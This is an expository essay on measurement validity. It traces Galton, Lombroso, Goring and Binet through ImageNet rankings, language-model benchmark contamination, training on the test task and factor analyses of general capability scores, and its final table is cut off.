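Galton had reported that the most successful Cambridge students had slightly larger heads. His friend, the statistician Karl Pearson, checked this in 1906 with more than a thousand Cambridge cases, using degree results as the measure of ability. Ability correlated 0.111 with head length and 0.097 with head breadth, figures Pearson later repeated in his biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. The results for twelve-year-old schoolchildren were similar. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) had reported even weaker correlations among Cambridge graduates, 0.086 for length and 0.045 for breadth.

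The correlation of 0.111 was more than five times its probable error, so it was unlikely to be due to chance. Pearson granted that Galton had been formally correct, but considered the correlation useless for judging any individual. Suppose one student's head is about 12 mm longer than another's, which is a large difference. Guessing that the student with the longer head is the abler would be right about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for tossing a coin.

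Pearson's result was probably an unusually clear case of a real association that was useless as a measurement. A larger sample would have made him more certain that the correlation was not zero, but the forecast for any one student would have been just as poor.

### Lombroso's born criminal

The Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso judged people's inclinations from their bodies. In *Criminal Man*, first published in 1876, he claimed that some people are born criminals, throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution. The encyclopedia article *Lombroso, Cesare* says he expected to recognise them by physical and mental marks, or stigmata, which he thought differed between kinds of criminal. The marks he listed included large jaws, sloping foreheads and jutting ears. According to Knepper's *Laughing at Lombroso*, Lombroso's evidence included soldiers' tattoos, prisoners' artwork and the skulls of murderers,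 and few people thought highly of the idea even at first.

If 40 of 100 prisoners have jutting ears, we can't link the ears to crime without knowing how common they are among similar people outside prison. Lombroso sometimes made comparisons, for instance between the hair colour of criminals and of soldiers. But armies choose recruits for health and height, so a difference between prisoners and soldiers may come from that selection. He needed a comparison group of law-abiding people of the same age and class, which he mostly did not have.

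At a stormy congress in Paris in 1889, Lombroso proposed a proper test of his theory. He challenged his opponents to join a committee that would examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and promised to retract his theory if the groups turned out to be the same. The congress accepted, but the committee never did the work, on the ground that nobody could sort people into the three groups accurately. *Charles Goring's The English Convict* (Lombroso-Ferrero, 1914), his daughter Gina's review of a later work that set out to refute him, tells this story and calls the committee's reason a pretext. But the difficulty was serious, because a researcher who picks out born criminals by their ears can't then use them to test whether born criminals have unusual ears.

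### Goring's convicts

English prison doctors later took up the challenge on a much larger scale. Charles Goring and other doctors, with help from Pearson's laboratory, gathered data on 96 traits of more than 3,000 convicts (Driver, 1957, *Pioneers in Criminology XIV*). Goring took over the study, finished it, and published *The English Convict* in 1913.

Goring objected to Lombroso's method even more than to his findings. Lombroso had often judged by eye instead of measuring with instruments. To show how this could mislead, Goring made one composite picture from 30 imaginative portraits of criminals and another from 30 photographs, and the two looked very different. He also complained that Lombroso treated any large departure from the average as an abnormality, when it might only be unusual, like being very tall.

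Goring mostly compared convicts with one another. He argued that if physical marks went with criminality, burglars should look different from forgers, and men with many convictions should look different from men with few. He tested 37 physical traits against the type of crime, and only six gave a correlation above 0.15. The average correlation was 0.107, while chance alone would have produced about 0.075.

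For some traits he could also compare the convicts with students at Oxford, Cambridge and Scottish universities, British schoolboys, London professors, Scottish asylum patients, German recruits and the Royal Engineers, a corps of the British army. The convicts did not stand out in eye colour, hair colour, nose shape, left-handedness or cephalic index. Their cephalic index was almost identical to that of Oxford students. Their heads were slightly smaller than those of the Engineers.

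But the convicts, except those convicted of fraud, were shorter and lighter than the general population, even when Goring compared men of the same class and occupation. He also assessed the convicts as much less intelligent, and found a correlation of 0.66 between criminality and defective intelligence. In one of his tables, doctors had classed 95 of 948 convicts (10%) as mentally defective, compared with 56 of 12,213 other people (0.5%).

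Lombroso's daughter, Lombroso-Ferrero, expected Goring's book to be an attack but was delighted by it. Goring had concluded that convicts were physically and mentally the same as law-abiding people of equal age, height, class and intelligence. Lombroso-Ferrero replied that he had set aside the differences her father's school cared about. If criminals are on average smaller, duller and more antisocial, and were made that way, it matters little whether one calls them abnormal or unusual. But most American criminologists thought the book had refuted Lombroso's theory. Goring's figures do refute the claim that criminals have distinctive ears and noses, but not the idea that they are constitutionally different, which Goring himself believed.

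### What a conviction measures

Goring's own theory was that everyone has some degree of *criminal diathesis*, a tendency that in some people is strong enough to land them in prison. He couldn't observe it, so he inferred its strength from how often a man had been convicted and how much of his life he had spent in prison. Driver reports the obvious criticism that this explains who gets convicted rather than who commits crimes.

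Goring himself had supplied the best argument for this criticism. He suggested that convicts were small partly because weak men are worse at escaping arrest. If so, a conviction partly measures a man's ability to escape arrest. Dull men might be overrepresented among convicts for the same reason, since a dull thief is presumably easier to catch. Judging a language model's honesty by counting the lies it is caught telling has the same problem.

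The measurement of intelligence was weak too. Goring's investigators judged by impression whether a convict was intelligent, slightly intelligent, mentally weak or imbecilic, and they knew he was a convict. Other people had classified the general population for a Royal Commission survey, so some of the gap between 95 in 948 and 56 in 12,213 may come from different standards. Critics also pointed out that most convicts did not come from the same part of the population as professors and Oxford students.

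Goring was most confident about heredity, where his evidence was hardest to interpret. The correlation in criminality was 0.60 between convicts and their parents, and 0.45 between convicts and their brothers. He knew that fathers might pass on criminality by example as well as by heredity. But he argued that theft has to be learned and arson does not, so if sons learned crime from their fathers, the resemblance should be much stronger for theft. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.58 for stealing, burglary and fraud, and 0.45 for damage to property. He concluded that example accounted for only 0.05 to 0.1 of the correlation.

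This assumes that technique is the main thing a criminal father could teach. He could also raise his children in a violent home, pass on a bad reputation with the police or teach them a low opinion of the law, and these might lead to arson as easily as to theft. The correlation combines several causes, as it does for prices and quantities in Koopmans's market, and Goring needed a doubtful assumption to separate them. He nevertheless recommended regulating the reproduction of people with feeble-mindedness, epilepsy, insanity or "defective social instinct".

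Others kept looking for physical signs of criminality. In the 1930s the Harvard anthropologist Earnest Hooton had assistants measure some 20,000 criminals in ten American states. Time magazine reported that he again found them physically inferior to other people. But his comparison group was small and included firemen, who have to be strong to get the job. Goring had warned of this kind of selection in 1913, when he noted that policemen are taller than other citizens because police forces turn short men away.

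### Binet and Simon's scale

The French psychologist Alfred Binet had also measured schoolchildren's heads, but those of the best and worst pupils differed by about a millimetre, too little to be useful. He and a colleague, N. Vaschide, compared other tests with pupils' standing in class. Wissler noted that memory for numbers correlated somewhat with standing, but reaction time did not.

In 1904 the French government set up a commission on children who couldn't keep up in ordinary classes. Schools needed a way to identify these children that did not depend on one teacher's opinion, and in 1905 Binet and the doctor Théodore Simon published a scale to do this. It had 30 tasks in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the child followed a lighted match with his eyes. Later tasks included naming objects in a picture, repeating numbers and making a sentence from three given words. In the last, the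 child had to explain the difference between pairs of abstract words, such as weariness and sadness.

Binet and Simon tried the tasks on about 50 children aged three to eleven whose teachers considered them normal for their age, and on others already known to be backward. A task was useful if older children passed it more often than younger ones, and normal children more often than backward ones. In 1908 they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. If a nine-year-old could manage only the tasks for six-year-olds, he was three years behind.

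This was the independent estimate that Galton had asked for. Cattell had chosen his tests because laboratories could measure the results exactly, and then looked for something they might indicate. Binet and Simon started with the practical question and kept whatever helped to answer it. They accepted sensory tests, and one task was to arrange five small weights in order, but most of the others resembled schoolwork. We can see without a theory of the mind why a child who can't follow instructions or explain a word will probably struggle in class, whereas sensitivity to pressure on the forehead has no such connection with school.

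Binet and Simon thought that the main ingredient of intelligence was judgement, or good sense, but they had no equation linking judgement to the number of tasks passed. Binet later remarked that it hardly mattered what the tests were so long as there were many of them. In 1905 he and Simon denied that their scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities can't be laid end to end like lengths. They said that it ranked children, which was enough for the schools.

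Later tests of the same kind have predicted school results well. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, totalling more than 100,000 pupils, and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence tests and school marks. They corrected for unreliable measurement and selected samples, the two faults in Wissler's study, so his correlation of −0.02 is not directly comparable, but the difference is large even allowing for this.

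Using school as the standard also meant that a low score could identify a child who needed help, but not the cause. Poor teaching, bad hearing or speaking another language at home can hold children back in class as well as on the test. Binet thought many of these children could improve, and he designed exercises for them.

Henry Goddard, who brought the scale to the United States, took low scores as evidence of a permanent, inherited defect. In 1913 his assistants gave a version of it, through interpreters, to about 150 immigrants arriving at Ellis Island, and he classed roughly four fifths of them as feeble-minded. Many had never been to school, and some had just crossed the Atlantic in steerage. Binet and Simon had checked their tasks against the progress of children in Paris schools, but Goddard had no comparable evidence about how adults with these scores managed in ordinary life.

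## ImageNet rankings, and what changed with language models

Binet and Simon needed little theory of intelligence because they checked their scale against children's progress at school. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, had neither a theory of recognition nor an outside standard like this. Yet its rankings led researchers to better systems for most of the 2010s, which makes it the strongest case that a benchmark can work without a theory of what it measures. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks the rankings were the part of its results worth trusting. Rankings of language models are harder to trust because developers prepare their models for the tests to different degrees.

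### The contest

In the ImageNet Challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The organisers collected the pictures from the web and paid crowdworkers to check the labels. A system could make five guesses about each picture and was marked right if one of them matched the label.

This scoring was crude. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, imagine a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A system whose five guesses are miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks, even if the picture shows a dog in a street. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures plausibly fit more than one label.

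The contest nevertheless changed the field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, and most researchers in computer vision soon switched to neural networks. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015.

Contestants trained their systems on one set of pictures and the organisers tested them on another, so that a system couldn't get a perfect score by memorising the answers. If the test pictures are a large random sample from some source, and nobody has used them to build the system, its error rate on them is a good estimate of its error rate on further pictures from that source. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this inference needs statistics but hardly any theory of measurement. Theory is needed when someone claims that the system has become better at classifying images in general.

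Researchers did not keep to the statistical conditions either. They tested on the same public pictures for years and kept whatever changes raised the score, so their systems were no longer independent of the test. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works.

### Why a ranking needs less

Scores can be wrong and still put two systems in the right order. If one system recognises 90 per cent of pictures and another 80 per cent, but a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, they will score about 81 and 72 per cent. Both scores are too low, but the better system still comes first. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per picture.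 The money saved on extra labels can pay for more pictures.

However, the errors must not favour one system. If crowdworkers often label huskies as wolves, a system that makes the same mistake will gain an unfair advantage over one that doesn't.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how well ImageNet's scores and rankings would survive a change of pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new test set by the original procedure. They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original builders had used, chose ones uploaded at about the same time, and gave crowdworkers much the same instructions. They then ran more than 60 existing systems on 10,000 new pictures. These are some of the results, counting only each system's first guess:

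| System | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equated with about five years of progress, but the order of the systems hardly changed. The main changes in the table are at the top, where less than half a point had separated first place from fourth. The ranking therefore distinguished well between generations of systems, but not between systems with nearly equal scores.

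### Why the scores fell and the order held

Chance could not explain the fall, since with 10,000 pictures it usually shifts a score by a point at most. The results also counted against a likelier cause, years of tuning to the same test pictures. The newest systems had been open to the most tuning, yet they lost slightly less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out, however, that tuning had inflated every ImageNet score by the same amount. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little evidence of tuning to the test in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. It compared rankings on the test set that contestants used to check their progress with the final rankings, which the organisers decided on a separate set used only once.

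They suspected the choice of pictures instead. They made several test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how readily crowdworkers had accepted each picture as an example of its class. Systems scored on average 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the pictures were those workers accepted most readily, but 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match the original's acceptance rates. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed that this matching had gone wrong because only a few workers had judged each picture, so some hard pictures had seemed easy by chance. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the fall remained unexplained.

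Recht and colleagues also showed how the order could stay the same on a harder test, using a simple item response model with a skill level for each system and a difficulty for each picture. Suppose two systems get 84 and 69 per cent right on pictures of equal difficulty. If every picture becomes harder by half a unit, the model predicts 69 and 50 per cent. The order can't change in the model, because each system has a single skill level that applies to every picture. If one system were better at dogs and another at furniture, the order would depend on how many pictures of each were in the test. Recht and colleagues offered the model as an illustration and did not claim it was true.

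In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the ranking would hold on a dataset that differed much more from ImageNet. They chose 1,000 classes that do not occur in ImageNet and selected pictures from the web by their captions, without anyone checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch, with the same amount of tuning for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order.

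Selecting pictures by caption may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Shirali and Hardt argue in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that people who look at pictures while choosing them tend to keep simple, stereotypical ones, and that choosing by caption avoids much of this.

Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He has also helped explain why the rankings held up despite so much reuse of the same test data. With Avrim Blum, he designed a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, so contestants learn little about the test from small accidental gains. Researchers may have followed a similar rule by paying attention only to clear improvements, but Hardt does not claim that anyone planned this, and he attributes much of the success to luck.

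The evidence supports using ImageNet to decide which design to develop further, but not to claim that a system sees as well as a person or to forecast its error rate in a hospital. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves warn against using their result to justify treating scores as measures of capability. ImageNet rankings also don't always hold on other datasets, as *LOVM* (2023) found in a study of how to choose among models that link pictures with text.

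### Models that arrive prepared

Salaudeen and Hardt could compare designs fairly because they trained them all on the same pictures. Developers of language models choose their own training data, often keep it secret, and take much of it from the web. The best-known danger is *contamination*, when test questions appear in the training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Developers can look for this by comparing the training and test texts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for copied passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

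A model can also be trained on the kind of question in a test without being trained on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task* and do not consider it cheating. Some developers add worked questions and answers to the training data, and others choose among mixtures of data according to which gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a more direct method, training a program to recognise documents similar to benchmark questions and keeping the most similar tenth of the training text.

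To see how much such practice mattered, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided 56 models into those trained before and after November 2023, by which time developers had begun to describe such methods. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

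Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all the models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. The researchers also tried two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). On these, a model's answer is normally the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no clear lead on either benchmark until the researchers rewrote them as multiple-choice tests.

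| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before equal preparation | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The adjustment also changed comparisons between developers' models. Before it, Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Llama 2, and Pythia models did no better than guessing. After it, the three families performed about equally well for the computation they had used.

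As a check, the team took only older models and gave some of them the extra training. Those models then led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when both groups were trained equally. This supports the explanation that the newer models led mostly because they had already had more of this kind of training.

The kind of practice the newer models had is clearer for MMLU than for GSM8K. When the team scored MMLU by which answer was the most likely continuation, the newer models' lead almost vanished. They had become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more. But training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as prepare it for a test. If the newer models had learned more arithmetic from their training data, their lead on GSM8K was real, even though the older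 models could catch up with the same training. Someone who wants to use a model as it is has no reason to discount its score for what it learned in training.

### Follow-ups

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept this point. They distinguish a model's performance as released from its *potential*, which is its performance after the same preparation as other models. They ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on examples from that benchmark.

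They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 88 per cent of pairs, up from 76. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. But agreement between mathematics and language-understanding benchmarks also rose, from 0.52 to 0.72, so a more consistent ranking does not show that a test measures the ability it is named for. The largest models were about 200 times the size of the smallest, which makes some agreement easy to get, though this was equally true before the extra training.

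Preparing models equally requires suitable training examples and the ability to train every model. Outsiders usually can't train the strongest commercial ones. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the first requirement by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) without a separate training set. This method made model rankings on GSM8K more similar to those on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark.

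*Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyses the competition between developers as a game. With current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If all models are prepared equally, and under some mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. The proof assumes that each model has such a quality, but it does not show that real models can be ranked in a single order. This gap matters especially for scores that combine many benchmarks.

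### Guiding and certifying

In the 2026 essay *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, of Stanford University's AIMS lab, draws a distinction that explains much of the quarrel over benchmarks. Koyejo compares a benchmark that guides development to a compass, because it must point in the right direction. One that shows a system is ready for use is like a certificate, and its score level must be meaningful. Evaluators of social programmes have called these two uses formative and summative evaluation since 1967.

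A developer who follows a misleading score wastes some training, but if a regulator relies on one, the people harmed may have had no part in the decision. A company can also try a product out before committing to it, while a regulator often has to decide before any such trial.

Construct validity matters for benchmarks used as compasses as well as for those used as certificates. Koyejo says that there must be good reason to trust a benchmark in either role. Suppose a developer wants a model that knows more, and keeps any change to the training data that raises the model's MMLU score. The model may only get better at answering multiple-choice questions. The developer therefore needs to know whether MMLU measures knowledge, even without using the score to certify anything.

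ImageNet's users mostly didn't have to decide which idea of image classification was right, because designs ranked in much the same order under several reasonable ones. Language benchmarks often produce different rankings, so a developer has to say which ability matters. Giving every model the same preparation for a test doesn't remove this choice, since someone must still decide whether skill at multiple choice is part of the ability or only a result of practising for the test.

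Certificates do not always need a construct. A post office that wants a machine to read handwritten postcodes can test it on 10,000 envelopes drawn at random from its own mail. If the machine misreads 50, the true error rate is probably between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent. The post office can rely on this estimate without a theory of reading, as long as it has some assurance that next month's envelopes will resemble this month's. A regulator judging a general-purpose language model cannot draw a comparable sample, because people will use the model for tasks that nobody has listed. The regulator therefore needs some reason to think that success on the test and success on those tasks depend on the same ability.

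## General capability scores computed from many benchmarks

A regulator could use test results to judge how a model would do on unlisted tasks if success on nearly all tasks depended on one ability. Several research groups now combine many benchmarks into a single score of general capability. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, which seems to support this approach. The combined score summarises that pattern well, but the pattern has at least two other possible causes, so it does not prove that a single ability exists.

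### Three ways to get one number

The simplest method is to average the benchmark scores. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) compares this to taking the temperature of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators: some tubes of unknown liquid with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight respond, for example because a liquid passes its mark or somebody flinches, the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would usually get a higher number, but the same tea could also get a higher number with a different set of objects.

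*Factor analysis*, which grew out of Spearman's work, gives the tests different weights according to how they correlate. With a single factor, the formula is

x = λf + e

Here x is a model's score on one test, measured in standard deviations from the average, and f is the model's position on the general factor. The *loading* λ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e is everything peculiar to the test. If the e terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would therefore correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst works back from the correlations to the loadings. For the first test, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, and the loading is the square root of that, 0.9. The factor accounts for 81, 64 and 49 per cent of the variance in the three tests, or about 65 per cent on average, which researchers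 report as the "variance explained". With four or more tests, the correlations can be inconsistent with the formula, so the analyst can check whether one factor is enough.

*Principal component analysis* is a similar method that leaves out the e term. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible, including some of the variance specific to each test.

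*Item response theory* usually works with single questions. In its three-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. Take a four-option question with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.25. A model with an ability of 1 gets it right 45 per cent of the time, and a model with an ability of 3 gets it right 80 per cent of the time. A computer program estimates the abilities and the question parameters together, by searching for the values that best fit the recorded answers. Two models with the same number of correct answers can get different abilities if one of them did better on the questions with a high a.

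### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2025. Anson Ho and colleagues explained the method that year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treat each benchmark as if it were one question and drop the guessing term, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

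Plain averages would be misleading here because benchmarks go out of date. Developers stop running the easy ones, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. In this invented example, α is 1 for both benchmarks and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy benchmark (%) | Hard benchmark (%) | Plain average (%) | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | not run | 90 | 2.2 |
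| Middle | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 2.9 |
| New | not run | 40 | 40 | 3.9 |

The average puts the models in the wrong order. The formula uses the middle model, which was run on both benchmarks, to calculate that the hard benchmark is 4.3 units harder than the easy one. It then ranks the new model first. It also predicts the missing scores, 11 per cent for the old model on the hard benchmark and 98 per cent for the new model on the easy one. Anyone who can still run the models can check those predictions.

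The fitted numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154. With a 4-point lead, Gemini 3 Pro should beat GPT-5 on most benchmarks, by a margin that depends on each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The lead can't be read as a 3 per cent difference in capability, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

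Epoch also uses the index to measure the speed of progress. In December 2025 it reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. This claim depends on the scale of the index as well as its ranking of models. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. If we replaced every capability and difficulty with its exponential and rewrote the formula to match, the new formula would fit the benchmark scores exactly as well, but the three models would have capabilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the second. The benchmark scores give no reason to prefer either scale, so anyone who reports an acceleration has to give some other reason for choosing one.

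### One large factor

The index gives each model a single capability score, which would make little sense if models' strengths were unrelated. Ryan Burnell and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether they are related in 2023, with only 29 models. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but their factor model fitted the data poorly.

Later studies with more models found one factor much larger than the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) summarises one of them, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). That study took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on openly available models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general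 factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. In people, according to Ilić and Gignac, tests of different mental abilities correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Ilić and Gignac had hoped to find the separate abilities of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben recommends as a starting network. They could not get an acceptable fit while keeping those abilities separate. They found only one factor besides the general one, and it combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Freiesleben would probably suspect the benchmarks before the theory, and there is some reason to, because most of the tests were MMLU subjects and so shared a format.

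*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a more varied set, ten well-known benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and practical tasks. Across 156 models, a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. The researchers took this as strong evidence of a general capability, and also as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

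These percentages partly reflect which models the researchers included. Wissler's correlations shrank because his students were so alike, but collections of language models often span a wide range of ability, which makes correlations larger. If we tested six-year-olds and adults together, nearly every mental test would correlate strongly with every other. A leaderboard with both tiny and enormous models will show a large general factor for the same reason, even if the best few models differ mainly in what they are good at. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a sign of such differences in 2025. After the general component, the next largest pattern in Epoch's benchmark data separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from the rest. Burnham called this pattern "Claudiness" because Claude models showed it most strongly.

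### Many skills that look like one

Spearman thought a certain pattern of correlations could only come from a general factor. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson produced the same pattern by throwing dice. Each of his made-up test scores was the sum of many independent throws, and different tests happened to share some of those throws.

A modern version assumes 100 uncorrelated skills. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 50. Any two tests share about 25 skills, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55 per cent, of the variance, and each of the others explains about 5 per cent. A researcher would see one dominant component even though no skill affects every test.

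Factor analysis doesn't reveal the difference either. Suppose one test draws on 64 of the 100 skills and another on 25. They share 16 on average, so their correlation is 16 / √(64 × 25), or 0.4. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 gives the same correlation. In Thomson's model, a test's loading is the square root of the fraction of skills it uses, so the correlations fit the one-factor formula, apart from chance variation in the overlaps.

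A combined score would still predict performance on another broad exam fairly well in such a world. The average of the ten tests would correlate about 0.67 with an eleventh test made the same way, because all of them sample the same 100 skills. But it would correlate only about 0.1 with any single skill, so it would be almost no use for predicting performance in a job that depends on one particular skill.

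To find out whether the tests depend on a single ability or on Thomson's many skills, researchers would have to change a model's abilities and see which scores rise. If a developer improved one of Thomson's skills, scores on about half the tests would rise a little and the rest would stay the same. If the tests depend on a single ability, improving it would raise all the scores in proportion to the tests' loadings. Further correlations among finished models would not distinguish the two explanations, for the same reason that more data from Koopmans's market would not reveal the slope of demand.

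### Shared size and training

Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow. Language models also vary widely in size, and larger ones usually receive more training. If size accounts for half the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, and the benchmarks have nothing else in common, their scores will still correlate at 0.5.

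Kearns set out to separate size from capability, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis found one factor with 72 per cent of the variance that the subtasks shared. It was closely related to the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, which accounted for 47 per cent of its variation. In Kearns's own model, capabilities depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and each subtask has its own measurement error:

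B = L(w log n) + E

B stands for the scores, n for the number of parameters, and w for the effect of n on each capability. L contains the loadings and E contains the errors.

Kearns also converted the scores to a logistic scale, which treats an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent as nearly four times as large as one from 50 to 55, because it halves the remaining mistakes. A linear scale treats the two as equal. After both changes the dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns concluded that it had been an artefact of size.

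| Scale of scores | Size in the model? | Shares of the largest factors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72, 16 |
| Logistic | No | 41, 37, 14 |
| Logistic | Yes | 41, 36, 14 |

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The large factor broke up when Kearns changed the scale, and adding size made almost no further difference. Including size improved two indices that balance fit against complexity but made four other measures of fit slightly worse. The result is still important because it means the dominance of a general factor can depend on the scale chosen for percentages.

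Model size explains only part of why models that do well on one subtask tend to do well on others. When Kearns adjusted each subtask for the number of parameters, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation might come from a general ability, or from the amount and quality of the training data, which Kearns didn't include.

Kearns then left out each subtask in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and tested these estimates by using the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the missing subtask to predict the highest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.156 for Kearns's model, 1.473 for a rival based on principal components and 3.561 for size (the number of parameters) alone. The difference between the first two may well be due to chance, and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single subtask. But size alone did worst on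 all 19 subtasks, so scores on other tests contain a good deal of useful information that size does not.

### Tests made for people

Some researchers avoid building new measures by giving models tests that psychologists have already validated on people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives two reasons why the scores may not mean the same thing for models. Psychologists estimated each question's difficulty and loading from a human population, such as English-speaking adults, and these values may differ for language models. The construct may also not transfer, since psychologists developed it to describe creatures with bodies and social lives.

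Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested the first concern in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, with a method examiners use to find unfair questions. For each question, they checked whether people and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test were equally likely to answer correctly. One of their tests was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. Six chatbots took it 20 times each.

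| Chemistry question | Students correct (%) | Chatbots correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92 | 48 |
| 17 | 48 | 98 |
| 20 | 55 | 100 |
| 22 | 66 | 24 |
| Average of all 22 | 71 | 76 |

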